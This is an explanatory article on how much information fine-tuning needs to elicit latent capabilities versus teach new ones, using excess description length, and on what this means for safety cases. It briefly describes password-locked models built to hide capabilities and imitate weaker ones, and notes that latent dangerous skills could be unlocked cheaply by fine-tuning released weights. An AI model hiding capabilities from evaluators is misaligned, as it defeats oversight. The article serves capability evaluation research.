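# Eliciting latent capabilities versus teaching new ones: how much information fine-tuning needs, and what that means for safety cases

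## What is the difference between eliciting a capability and teaching one?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can elicit a capability that the model already has but does not show, or teach it knowledge or skill that it did not have. Test scores go up either way, but *Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example bring out a large part of what the model can do.

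A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very long list of numbers that developers adjust during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then refines the base model. One common form is supervised fine-tuning, which uses training examples also called demonstrations. Each example pairs an input, such as a question, with a label, which is the output the trainer wants.

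### What a prediction costs

Given an input, the model assigns a probability to every possible label. The trainer uses the probability p that the model gave to the right label to compute a penalty called the loss, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The trainer repeats this for each example. To check that the model is getting better at the task and has not just memorised its examples, the trainer measures the average loss on held-out test data, which are examples kept out of training.

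The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right label. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit when p = 1/2, 3 bits when p = 1/8, about 10 bits when p = 1/1000, and less than 0.02 bits when p = 0.99. The unit comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of the model, and the sender wants to transmit the right label. They can agree on a code that uses shorter strings of zeros and ones for labels the model rates as more likely. If the model splits its probability equally between two labels, one binary digit is enough to identify the right one. If it splits it equally among eight, the sender needs three digits, from 000 to 111.

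So the loss is the length of the message still needed to tell the model the answer. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account of elicitation and teaching on this reading of loss, including the measure in its title.

### Three starting points

A harmless test might use an unfamiliar sign for multiplication, so that the right answer to 6 # 7 is 42.

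Multiplication is a latent capability of the misreading model, which multiplies correctly when it sees × but has never seen #. Given 6 # 7, it assigns equal probability to eight readings of the sign: addition (13), subtraction (−1), multiplication (42), division (6/7), raising to a power (279,936), taking the larger number (7), taking the smaller (6), and writing the digits side by side (67). The correct answer, 42, has a probability of 1/8, so its label provides 3 bits of information.

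Another model correctly interprets # as multiplication but lacks the capability to multiply. It assigns equal probability to eight plausible-looking numbers, one of which happens to be right, so the correct label also provides 3 bits of information.

A careless model reads the sign correctly and can multiply, but it assigns only half its probability to the right product, so each label takes 1 bit to encode. Donoway and colleagues also count fine-tuning such a model as elicitation, because it improves a capability the model has already demonstrated.

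The careless model can be identified immediately. A test can't distinguish the misreading model from the non-multiplying model, because it only compares outputs with right answers, and the two models have the same accuracy and the same loss. In this toy case, an examiner could type 6 × 7 and see which model is which. With a real capability, nobody may know what the equivalent of × is, or whether there is one.

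The two models respond differently to training. Suppose each is given the single example 6 # 7 = 42, a label that carries 3 bits of information for both. Only one of the misreading model's eight readings yields 42, so an ideal learner drops the other seven, and the answer to the next question, 8 # 9, carries almost no new information. The non-multiplying model has learned only one product. For this model, the answer to 8 # 9 still carries 3 bits, as will each product it has not yet seen, until it has learned either the whole table or the rule behind it.

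Donoway and colleagues call the misreading model's jump "hypothesis collapse". They illustrate it with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model may be able to produce any of these, and one example can show which kind of answer the task requires. But the example has to rule out the other readings. If the trainer had chosen 2 # 2 = 4, the symbol could still have meant addition, multiplication or powers, leaving log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty. Unlike ideal learners, real networks learn through small parameter changes, so they may need several passes over an example to learn from it.

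### Do such cases occur outside thought experiments?

Researchers have deliberately built models with latent capabilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models fine-tuned to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise.

A small experiment tested something close to the # example. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, rewrote ten linguistics olympiad puzzles about number words as mathematical problems. OpenAI's o1-mini performed at ceiling when the puzzles marked the operations with familiar signs such as + and ×, but it was no longer reliable when they used unfamiliar signs or invented words instead. This looks like a latent skill that the unfamiliar notation kept the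 model from using. It is not a pure case, though, because the solver must also work out which operation each new sign stands for, and the model may really have been weak at that.

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) removed this complication by supplying the key. They replaced digits and operators with words, listed what each word stood for, and asked for the sum. In one item, the sentence "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" encoded 34825 + 6071. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's v3 always recognised that the task was addition. The two models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1, sometimes did not, and o1 could answer the question about France instead. o1 was clearly able to add, but it did not always recognise that it was being asked to. Newer models may well pass both tests, but these failures still show that a model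 can fail at a task it has the ability to do.

Ordinary changes in wording can have the same effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings with the same meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. They call a model's capability "reliable" if it answers every wording correctly, and treat a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign of latent knowledge. The second standard is generous, because more wordings give a model more chances to be right by luck. Even so, a score from a single prompt misses some of what a model can do.

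Multiplying numbers of several digits is an example of a capability that a model can really lack. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examined why standard fine-tuning fails to teach it. (Transformers are the network design behind most current language models.) Training settled into a local optimum, a state that small parameter changes cannot improve, where the model lacked the links between distant digits that a long product requires. When the researchers added a second training target, the running sum of the calculation, the model learned to multiply. Teaching a capability can therefore take more than correct answers. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is also poor evidence that a skill is out of reach, because somebody else may try a better method.

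A capability can also move from one category to the other. Donoway and colleagues report that after a model was taught multiplication in operator notation, training it on a task that needed this skill became elicitation instead of teaching, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

### What counts as a concept

The misreading model lacks only the meaning of a sign, while the non-multiplying model lacks many things. To count what a model lacks, Donoway and colleagues divide a task into K distinct concepts, the separate pieces of knowledge or skill that the task requires. In their simplest model, every training example belongs to exactly one concept. The loss on a concept is high until the learner has seen an example of it and low from then on, and seeing an example of one concept doesn't affect the loss on the others.

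There are several defensible ways to count the concepts in multiplication. The table of single-digit products, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, has 100 entries. A learner that treats 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 as the same fact needs only 55. Leaving out the products with 0 and 1, which two short rules cover, reduces this to 36. Someone interested in long multiplication might instead count a handful of skills, such as recalling single-digit products, carrying, lining up the columns and adding the partial results. A learner that understands multiplication as repeated addition could be said to need a single concept.

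The analyst therefore partly chooses K, but the choice is not arbitrary, because the simple model includes a test. Two pieces of knowledge are separate concepts if learning one leaves the loss on the other unchanged. The result depends on the learner as well as the task. A model that already exploits the symmetry of multiplication has fewer concepts to learn than one that does not. Donoway and colleagues present the model as a conceptual illustration and chose its functional forms to keep the mathematics tractable. K is best treated as a way to reason about how much is missing, because nobody can determine its value directly from a real task such as writing software.

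### Most fine-tuning does several things at once

Fine-tuning on a real training set usually mixes elicitation with teaching. Suppose a model that knows most of its times table is trained on a thousand worked multiplication problems, each written with # as the multiplication sign and ending in a sentence like "The answer is 42". The model will learn what # means, which is elicitation, and fill the gaps in its times table, which is teaching. It will also learn to phrase its answers as the examples do.

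That last part, the output format, can badly distort the measurements. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the non-multiplying model's loss is 6 bits on the words "The answer is" and 3 bits on the number itself. A few examples are enough to bring the loss on the opening words close to zero. The total loss then falls from 9 bits to about 3, a drop of two thirds, even though the model multiplies no better than before. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself when measuring capability. They also acknowledge that format and capability are more entangled in real learning than in their simple models.

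Post-training raises scores on some tests much more than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares many models and finds that base models come close to the best post-trained models of similar training compute on a knowledge-heavy test such as MMLU-Pro, but score far below them on hard mathematics problems and instruction following. The large gain in mathematics does not show that post-training teaches mathematics while leaving knowledge unchanged, because we would expect the same gain if post-training elicited a skill that the base model had learned in pretraining but seldom used.

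Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that neither a gain after training nor the type of training shows by itself whether the training created a capability. Training on demonstrations can make a behaviour that the base model already produces more reliable, as often happens with instruction following and format control. It can also teach the model solutions from a stronger model or a human expert that the base model would practically never have reached. Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation using what they call accessible support, the behaviours a model can in practice produce within a stated budget.

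A capability that seems lost after fine-tuning may still be present, just as one that seems new may have been there already. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that, in controlled settings, fine-tuning changed the underlying capabilities only minimally, and fine-tuning the model again could "revive" a capability that had seemed lost.

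### Why the difference matters for safety

The misreading model needs only one worked example to give correct products, while the non-multiplying model has to be taught the times table. The same difference applies to a dangerous skill, such as help with making a toxin. If the skill is latent, a person with little data, little money and no expertise may be able to unlock it, because the hard part is already in the parameters. If it is absent, that person must first obtain examples that contain the missing knowledge, then train the model on enough of them. Donoway and colleagues describe this second barrier as higher and more predictable. But where good examples are easy to collect, the absence of a capability is only limited reassurance.

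These questions become pressing when a developer has to justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers typically write the safety case, and that they or a regulator can use it to decide, for instance, whether to deploy the system. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, the setting includes whatever fine-tuning strangers choose to do. In that setting, an inability argument, a safety case resting on the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous task, needs more evidence than a low test score, because the misreading model would have received the same score.

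## How can the information absorbed in fine-tuning be measured?

The misreading model and the non-multiplying model get the same test score, but we could tell them apart by adding up the bits needed to encode each new label during training. Donoway and colleagues do this with a measure called excess description length (EDL). EDL is the number of bits needed to send the training labels to someone whose model is learning from them, minus the number needed to send the same quantity of new labels after training.

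### Sending the labels instead of the model

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a language model and wants Bob to have an identical one. She could send him the parameters, which would take 16 billion bits for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. But Bob already has the original model, the training inputs and the exact training recipe, including the random seed, so she only needs to send the labels.

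Alice encodes the first label with the original model. If that model gives the right label a probability of 1/8, she needs 3 bits to send it. Bob decodes the label, and both train their copies of the model on it in the same way. The copies stay identical and usually get a little better at the task, so the second label tends to take fewer bits. They repeat this for the remaining labels. If Alice trained for several passes over the data, Bob can repeat those passes without receiving anything more from her.

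Statisticians call this prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". The length of Alice's whole message is the prequential description length:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Here n is the number of labels, and ℓᵢ is the loss on label i under a model trained only on the labels before it. MDL stands for "minimum description length", after the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together. A poor training recipe produces a longer message than necessary, so the calculated value may not be the minimum.

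Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that prequential coding can greatly shorten the message needed to send a dataset's labels. One of their datasets was MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Without a model, each label takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the full set takes 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network's parameters at 32 bits each would take more than 8.6 million bits, not counting the labels. Their best prequential code took 4,100 bits, and the network it produced classified 99.5% of new digits correctly.

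Coding each label with a model fully trained on all the earlier ones would require retraining from scratch for every new example, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. Blier and Ollivier therefore retrained only at set points and coded whole blocks of labels in between. Donoway and colleagues use less computation by calculating the code length from an ordinary training run. They record the loss on each batch of examples just before the model updates on it, and add up these losses over the first pass through the data.

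### Subtracting what the model still can't predict

Part of Alice's message has nothing to do with learning. If the finished model still has a loss of 0.5 bits on a typical new label, then the training labels would have cost about 0.5 bits each even if Bob had owned the finished model from the start. Donoway and colleagues subtract this part:

EDL = MDL − n × (final test loss)

Consider two fine-tuning runs with four labels each, both of which end at a test loss of 0.5 bits.

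| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | MDL | 4 × test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow run | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Fast run | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Measuring accuracy only before and after fine-tuning would not distinguish the two runs, because the original model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 in both and the finished models have the same test loss. In the fast run, the loss falls to its final level after one label, so that label accounts for the whole EDL. In the slow run, the losses on the four labels exceed the final test loss by 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

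Donoway and colleagues describe this area as the generalizable information that the model has absorbed. That phrase can mislead, because the slow run has "absorbed" twice as much even though the two finished models predict equally well. EDL is closer to a measure of how much information training used to produce an improvement than of how large the improvement was. This makes it useful here, since elicitation should use much less information than teaching for the same gain.

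If the loss never rises during training, EDL is at least the drop in loss from the first label to the final test, and at most n times that drop, where n is the number of labels. With four labels and a drop of 2.5 bits, EDL must be between 2.5 and 10 bits. The fast run is at the bottom of this range.

A low EDL can also mean that the model has learned almost nothing. For example, losses of 3, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.9, with a final test loss of 2.9, give an EDL of only 0.1 bits. If the improvement isn't reported alongside the EDL, this result could be mistaken for elicitation that needed very little information.

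### An identity with the name of a bound

Donoway and colleagues present one of their results as a "generalization bound". In machine learning, this usually means a guarantee about how a model will do on data it has not seen. Their proof gives something different, an exact decomposition of the improvement. On average over possible training sets,

initial loss − final loss = (initial loss − average loss during training) + EDL / n

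The average loss in the slow run is 7/4 = 1.75 bits, so the total improvement of 2.5 bits splits into 1.25 and 1.25. In the fast run the average is 1.125 bits, so the split is 1.875 and 0.625. These are single runs, but the arithmetic is the same. A model that learns quickly spends most of the run near its final loss, so its EDL term is small.

This equation helps us interpret EDL per example. As long as training doesn't make the model worse, the first term can't be negative, so EDL per example can't exceed the total improvement. We can't use the equation to predict how well a model will generalise, because computing EDL already requires the final test loss.

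### Why it is usually positive, and why random labels give zero

The model has not yet trained on a label when Alice encodes it, so the label's expected code length equals the model's current test loss. Expected EDL is therefore the sum, over all labels, of the model's test loss when Alice encodes the label minus the finished model's test loss. If no update raises the expected test loss, none of these differences is negative, so expected EDL is not negative either.

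Donoway and colleagues call training that meets this condition "population-monotonic". Training usually meets it if the steps are small enough, or if it stops before the model starts to overfit (fit its training examples at the expense of new ones). Large steps that overshoot can break the condition, and so can training far too long on a small dataset. For example, if a run has four losses of 1 bit each but ends with a test loss of 1.5 bits, its EDL is 4 − (4 × 1.5) = −2 bits. A message can't have a negative length, so this result can't be read as an amount of information, though it does show that the training did harm.

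Random labels are a good test of whether the measure detects learning or just training effort. Suppose each of 1,000 questions gets a label drawn at random from eight. A model that starts by giving each option equal probability needs 3 bits per label, or 3,000 bits in all. After many passes it may have memorized all 1,000 labels, but this doesn't change the message, which encodes each label only as the model first encounters it. Memorization doesn't help with new questions either, so 1,000 new labels would also take 3,000 bits, and EDL is 3,000 − 3,000 = 0.

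A better code would not have helped Alice. Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that almost every random sequence of labels needs nearly its full length, whatever the method, because there are too few short messages to represent them all. They also trained a network on MNIST with true and with fake labels, using a method that explicitly counts the information in the parameters as part of the description length. That information made up about half of the description length with true labels, but the parameters ended up containing none with fake labels.

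The result of zero assumes that the model starts with roughly equal probability on all eight labels and doesn't become overconfident during training. If it starts out strongly favouring one label, it will learn to spread probability more evenly, which improves its predictions on new questions and gives a positive EDL. If memorising 1,000 random labels makes it so confident in wrong answers that the test loss climbs to 5 bits, EDL is −2,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues' proof that the expected value is zero relies on training being population-monotonic, and heavy memorisation can break that condition. In practice, a trainer can shuffle the labels of a real dataset, stop before overfitting and check that EDL falls to about zero.

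### How EDL differs from its relatives

EDL is one of several measures that start from the same message and subtract different things. The last column of this table gives their values for the 1,000 random labels, assuming the model has memorised them perfectly and its test loss has stayed at 3 bits.

| Measure | What it subtracts from the cost of the labels | Bits for 1,000 memorised random labels |
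|---|---|---|
| Plain MDL | Nothing | 3,000 |
| Regret | The cost of the same labels under the finished model | 3,000 |
| Surplus description length | The cost at a target loss, here 3 bits | 0 |
| EDL | The cost of as many new labels under the finished model | 0 |

Plain MDL keeps growing after learning has stopped. If both the slow run and the fast run continued for another 96 labels at 0.5 bits each, their MDLs would rise to 55 and 52.5 bits, almost the same, while their EDLs would stay at 5 and 2.5 bits.

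This growth can mislead people who compare models. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compared raw image pixels with the internal features of two networks, to find which input lets a small classifier learn from the fewest labels. With 60 MNIST labels, the features of a network trained to compress and rebuild the digits scored best on MDL. With about 32,000 labels, those of a network trained to classify photographs scored best, by more than two to one.

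Their remedy was surplus description length (SDL). The user picks a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and SDL is the sum of the expected loss above ε over an unlimited stream of examples. Once the learner gets below ε, further data adds nothing to the total. If the data runs out before that, SDL can only be given as a lower bound, as it was for all three of their results with 60 labels. Donoway and colleagues restate SDL slightly differently, as MDL minus n times the best loss the model class could achieve. No finished model can beat that loss on average, so expected EDL is never larger than this version of SDL. EDL and SDL per example converge if the model approaches the best achievable loss as the data grows.

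A trainer can compute EDL from any finite dataset without knowing the best possible loss. However, EDL uses whatever performance the run happened to reach, whereas Whitney and colleagues fix the performance and measure the information needed to reach it. A fixed target is the more natural choice for a safety question such as "how much information would bring this model up to a dangerous level?" A trainer who uses EDL to answer that question has to compare runs that end at the same test loss, as the slow and fast runs do.

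Regret differs from EDL only in that the finished model is scored on its training labels instead of new ones. For memorised noise, this makes regret 3,000 bits, because the finished model predicts its training labels perfectly. Regret therefore includes what the model has memorised as well as what it can use elsewhere. One advantage of regret is that it requires no test data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between regret and the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, across 540 image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, which imply that regret equals EDL plus n times the gap in loss. Still, a large regret can be a warning that a network has memorised its data, which EDL does not count.

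### Are these bits really in the parameters?

EDL may not measure an amount of information stored in the model. Blier and Ollivier encouraged that reading when they interpreted the difference between the prequential code length and the finished model's loss as information that the parameters contain about the data.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses nearly the same area under the loss curve for a prequential estimate of how much structure a model has extracted from a dataset, and explains why the estimate is only heuristic. The estimate subtracts one code length from another. Each length is an upper limit on the shortest possible description, but the difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The argument for the estimate also shows only that some program of about the estimated length could reproduce the model, and that program might take far too long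 to run. The paper compares the estimate with a stricter method that produces an explicit code for the trained model. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, although the two correlated well across datasets. EDL is probably also more trustworthy for ranking runs than as a literal count of bits in the parameters.

Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by various quantities to make comparisons easier. EDL per example is 1.25 bits in the slow run and 0.625 bits in the fast one. They judge whether a run is eliciting or teaching mainly by how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. In their coupon-collector model of teaching, it first rises and then falls. When labels vary in length, they divide EDL by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time.

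*Bits That Count* also divides the absorbed information by the number of trainable parameters. This matters most for adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay frozen. LoRA is the common kind. An adapter with 1,000 parameters that absorbs 5 bits holds 0.005 bits per parameter, which should leave plenty of room. One that has to absorb thousands of bits may run out of space, and the paper uses this idea to predict when LoRA will do worse than fine-tuning the whole model.

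### How format learning distorts the result

The non-multiplying model from earlier starts with a loss of 6 bits on the opening words "The answer is" and 3 bits on the number. Suppose the loss on the opening words falls to 1 bit after one example and to zero after two, while the loss on the number stays at 3 bits because the model isn't learning to multiply.

After one example, MDL is 9 bits and the test loss is 4, so EDL is 5. After two examples, MDL is 13 and the test loss is 3, so EDL is 7, or 3.5 per example. EDL then stays at 7 however many examples follow, so by the tenth it has dropped to 0.7 per example. Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern, a small total with a steadily falling figure per example, from elicitation. The model did pick up something easy, but it was a turn of phrase, and someone looking for a latent ability to multiply could easily mistake the pattern for evidence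 of that ability.

If the trainer scores only the number, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, the effect disappears. Ten labels at 3 bits each take 30 bits to encode, and ten new ones would take the same, so EDL is zero. The trainer can instead deal with the format before measuring, by giving clear instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

The paper describes the distortion in two ways that don't quite match. In the main text, EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format and rise later as it acquires the capability. In the detailed derivation, it rises from the start, while the model is learning both. The two patterns are compatible if the speed of format learning varies. A trainer will see the early rise if the model needs dozens of examples to learn the format, but if one or two are enough, as in the example above, the rise ends too early to appear on a plot.

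Scoring the answer alone works best when the answer is short and has only one acceptable form. Even a number can be written as "42" or "forty-two", and the model has to learn which one the trainer wants. In a long answer, such as a computer program, it may not be possible to clearly separate the tokens that show skill from those that show style.

### What else moves the number

The slow run and the fast run could come from the same model and the same four labels if the trainer used smaller steps in the slow run. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a simple regression problem in which two learners differ only in that one takes steps ten times smaller. That learner improves more slowly and has a larger MDL. If both end at the same test loss, it also has the larger EDL.

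Training steps that are too large also cause problems. Blier and Ollivier found that large networks often overfit the first few examples and do worse than guessing. After 1,000 examples, one of their networks, trained on small photographs, was encoding new labels in fewer bits than guessing would need, but its total for all the labels so far was not lower until 5,000 examples.

Donoway and colleagues regard EDL's dependence on the training recipe as a feature, because training methods differ in how efficiently they use data. That is reasonable for comparing two models under one fixed recipe. It is less suitable for estimating how little information a determined outsider would need, because an EDL measured with a mediocre recipe reflects what that recipe needed, and a better one might reach the same performance with much less.

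Batch size has a similar effect. This follows from the definition, because the model can't update until the first batch is finished, so the original model has to encode all of it. If the trainer in the fast run had put all four labels in one batch, each might have taken 3 bits to encode, for an MDL of 12 bits and an EDL of 10. A skill that one example could unlock would then appear to need four times as much information as it does. Elicitation that needs very little information is therefore easier to detect when training starts with very small batches.

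A single EDL value is a noisy estimate that varies with the examples drawn and their order, and Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting its uncertainty. Errors in the test loss are a particular concern because the formula multiplies the test loss by n. With 1,000 training examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss shifts EDL by 10 bits, four times the EDL of the fast run. A few bits of elicitation are therefore much easier to detect with a small training set and a large test set.

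The measurement also depends on the choice of test questions. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that lowers the loss on 1% of the test questions by 3 bits each, the average test loss falls by only 0.03 bits. An average like that could obscure a rare but dangerous skill, so such a skill needs its own test set.

EDL measures prediction and doesn't show how the model makes its predictions. One model might have learned a rule and another, with equal EDL, a superficial pattern that also works on the test data. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with a label to encode. Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, to future work.

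EDL counts only the labels, because Bob has the inputs and the training recipe before Alice sends anything. This is perhaps the most awkward gap for claims about tiny amounts of information, since the choice of inputs can also be informative. In the # example, the answer to 6 # 7 settles what the sign means, while the answer to 2 # 2 leaves three readings open. A trainer who knows to ask about 6 and 7 has contributed something that EDL doesn't count separately.

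The same goes for settings. Blier and Ollivier note that Alice may have to send a few numbers describing the recipe, and that these add little to the message. That is true of their messages, which run to thousands of bits, but not when a few bits may be enough to elicit a latent capability. If a researcher tries 1,000 different single examples and reports the one that worked best, identifying that example takes up to log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, none of which are counted in its EDL.

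## How does the data needed grow with the number of concepts?

Donoway and colleagues answer this question with two simple models. In their model of elicitation, the labels only have to identify one of m ways of responding that the language model already has, which takes log2 m bits regardless of how many concepts the task involves. In their model of teaching, each of the K concepts has to appear in the training data, so the information needed grows in proportion to K, and the number of randomly drawn examples needed can grow slightly faster. The contrast is real, but it depends on how the concepts are linked and how often each one appears, and some of the paper's claims about it are wrong.

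### Elicitation as selection

The misreading model had m = 8 possible readings of the sign #, so it needed 3 bits. With 1,024 readings, it would need 10. The formula doesn't include K. The right reading may use one multiplication fact or a thousand, but the labels don't have to supply those facts because they are already in the parameters.

Spreading the selection over several examples doesn't change the total. If the first example is 2 # 2 = 4, which three of the eight readings predict, its label carries log2(8/3), or about 1.4 bits. If 6 # 7 = 42 comes next, its label carries the remaining 1.6 bits. The total is again 3 bits, and every later label adds no bits.

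*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* derives a more general version of this limit. A sender with M codes to choose from can use log2 M bits to name the one that compresses the data most, then encode the data with it. The message is at most log2 M bits longer than the encoded data alone, however much data there is.

Some candidates may start out more likely than others. If the learner initially gives the right one a probability w, selecting it takes at most −log2 w bits. A way of responding with a starting probability of one in a million takes at most about 20 bits. So a capability may almost never show up under ordinary prompting and still take very little information to select. This assumes an ideal learner, and gradient training may well need more.

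### How much can one label carry?

Donoway and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a yes/no label can give the learner log2 m bits of information about which of m hypotheses is right, even though the label's entropy (its average code length under the best code) is at most 1 bit. This is false as a statement about averages, because the mutual information between two variables (the information one carries about the other) can't exceed the entropy of either.

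Two guessing games in lecture slides from the University of Liège show that a yes/no question yields more information on average when it splits the possibilities more evenly. In the first, a player finds a number from 0 to 63 by asking yes/no questions. Each question splits the remaining numbers in half, so each answer carries 1 bit and six answers identify the number. In the second, a submarine occupies one square of an eight-by-eight grid and the player fires at one square at a time. The first shot has a 1/64 probability of hitting, so a hit carries 6 bits, but a miss has a probability of 63/64 and carries only about 0.02 bits. The first shot therefore yields about 0.12 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits the grid in half.

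So one surprising yes/no label can take log2 m bits to encode and select one hypothesis out of m, but a yes/no label can't do this on average. The paper's formal proposition obscures this point in two ways. First, it limits what a single example can add to EDL to log2 of the number of possible labels, which would be 1 bit here, but the lucky hit adds 6. Second, it describes a case in which the label adds fewer bits to EDL than it removes from the learner's uncertainty about the hypotheses, but its own conditions rule that case out. They require that only one hypothesis fits the label and that every label fits the same number of hypotheses. There must then be as many labels as hypotheses, so the label adds exactly as many bits to EDL as it removes from the uncertainty.

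A trainer who knows where the submarine is can produce the 6-bit hit every time. Most of the information then lies in the choice of square, an input that EDL doesn't count. A single well-chosen yes/no example may therefore be enough to elicit a capability, but this is weak evidence about what a random one would do.

Longer labels can carry more information. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026, *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the code length of a demonstration is the sum of the code lengths of its tokens. A worked solution of 500 tokens, at an average of 1 bit each, has a code length of 500 bits. Much of that may be wording unrelated to the skill, but the solution has room for a method with many steps, unlike a "yes"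 label.

### Teaching as collection

To model teaching, Donoway and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem. Each cereal box contains one of K different coupons, all equally common, and a collector wants to know how many boxes it takes to get the full set. Here the boxes are training examples and the coupons are concepts. As in the simple model described earlier, each example teaches only one concept.

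The first example always brings a new concept. Once the model has met j concepts, the next example is new with probability (K − j)/K, so the expected wait is K/(K − j) examples. Adding up the waits gives

expected examples for full coverage = K(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

The sum in brackets is the K-th harmonic number. For K = 100 it is about 5.19, so covering every concept takes 519 examples on average. The usual approximation, K ln K, gives 461 because it omits a term of about 0.58K. More than half of the 519 examples go to the last ten concepts, which take 293, including 100 for the final one. The first 50 concepts take about 69.

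*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) derives the seemingly optimistic assumption that a concept can be learned from a single example. The derivation is for a simple mathematical model of training, and it requires that the model has enough capacity, trains for long enough, and learns each skill without affecting the others. If a learner needs to meet every concept twice, a formula in Doumas (2025), *Dixie cup problem in an interlacing process*, gives about 730 examples for K = 100, roughly 40 per cent more than if it needs to meet each concept once. Doumas also shows that the number of repeats doesn't affect the leading term when K is large, because the wait for the last few missing concepts dominates the total.

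More passes over the same data can help the model learn the concepts in it, but they don't add new ones. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about rare skills in pretraining, and it applies equally to fine-tuning. If none of the examples involves 7 × 8, a learner that stores products one by one will not learn it, however many passes it makes.

Forgetting can keep coverage below 100 per cent. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a closely related model in which a learner that meets a situation it hasn't mastered masters it with probability w, and one that meets a situation it has mastered forgets it with probability v. The share of situations mastered levels off at w/(w + v). If w = 0.9 and v = 0.1, that limit is 90 per cent, however much data the learner gets.

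### How much information does the collector absorb?

The same model gives a formula for EDL. The loss is L_low on a concept that has appeared in the training data and L_high on one that hasn't, and Δ = L_high − L_low. The number of examples per concept is u = n/K.

The probability that an example doesn't involve a given concept is 1 − 1/K, so the probability that none of n examples involve it is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. When K is large, this is close to e^(−u), where u = n/K. On average, then, n examples cover about K(1 − e^(−u)) concepts.

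Each training label costs at least L_low, and the first label for each concept costs Δ more. That gives the length of the whole message:

MDL = n × L_low + KΔ(1 − e^(−u))

After training, a new question falls on an unmet concept with probability e^(−u), so the test loss is L_low + Δe^(−u). Subtracting n times this from MDL removes L_low altogether, and replacing n with uK leaves

EDL = KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)]

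The probability that a concept never appears is e^(−u), and the probability that it appears exactly once is ue^(−u), so the bracket is the probability that it appears at least twice. EDL is therefore Δ times the expected number of concepts that have appeared at least twice. It grows slowly at first because hardly any concepts repeat among the first few examples.

The table below shows the results for K = 100 and Δ = 5 bits. The last column adds an ideal case of elicitation with the same starting loss, in which the model chooses among 32 ways of responding and the first example supplies the 5 bits needed to identify the right one.

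| Examples | Concepts met | Teaching: total EDL (bits) | Teaching: EDL per example | Elicitation: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 9 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 39% | 45 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 63% | 132 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 83% | 267 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| 519 | 99.4% | 483 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

In teaching, EDL per example rises to a peak at about 1.79K examples and then falls, while total EDL approaches a ceiling of KΔ, or 500 bits. In elicitation, total EDL is 5 bits from the first example on, so EDL per example can only decline. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference in shape to tell the two apart.

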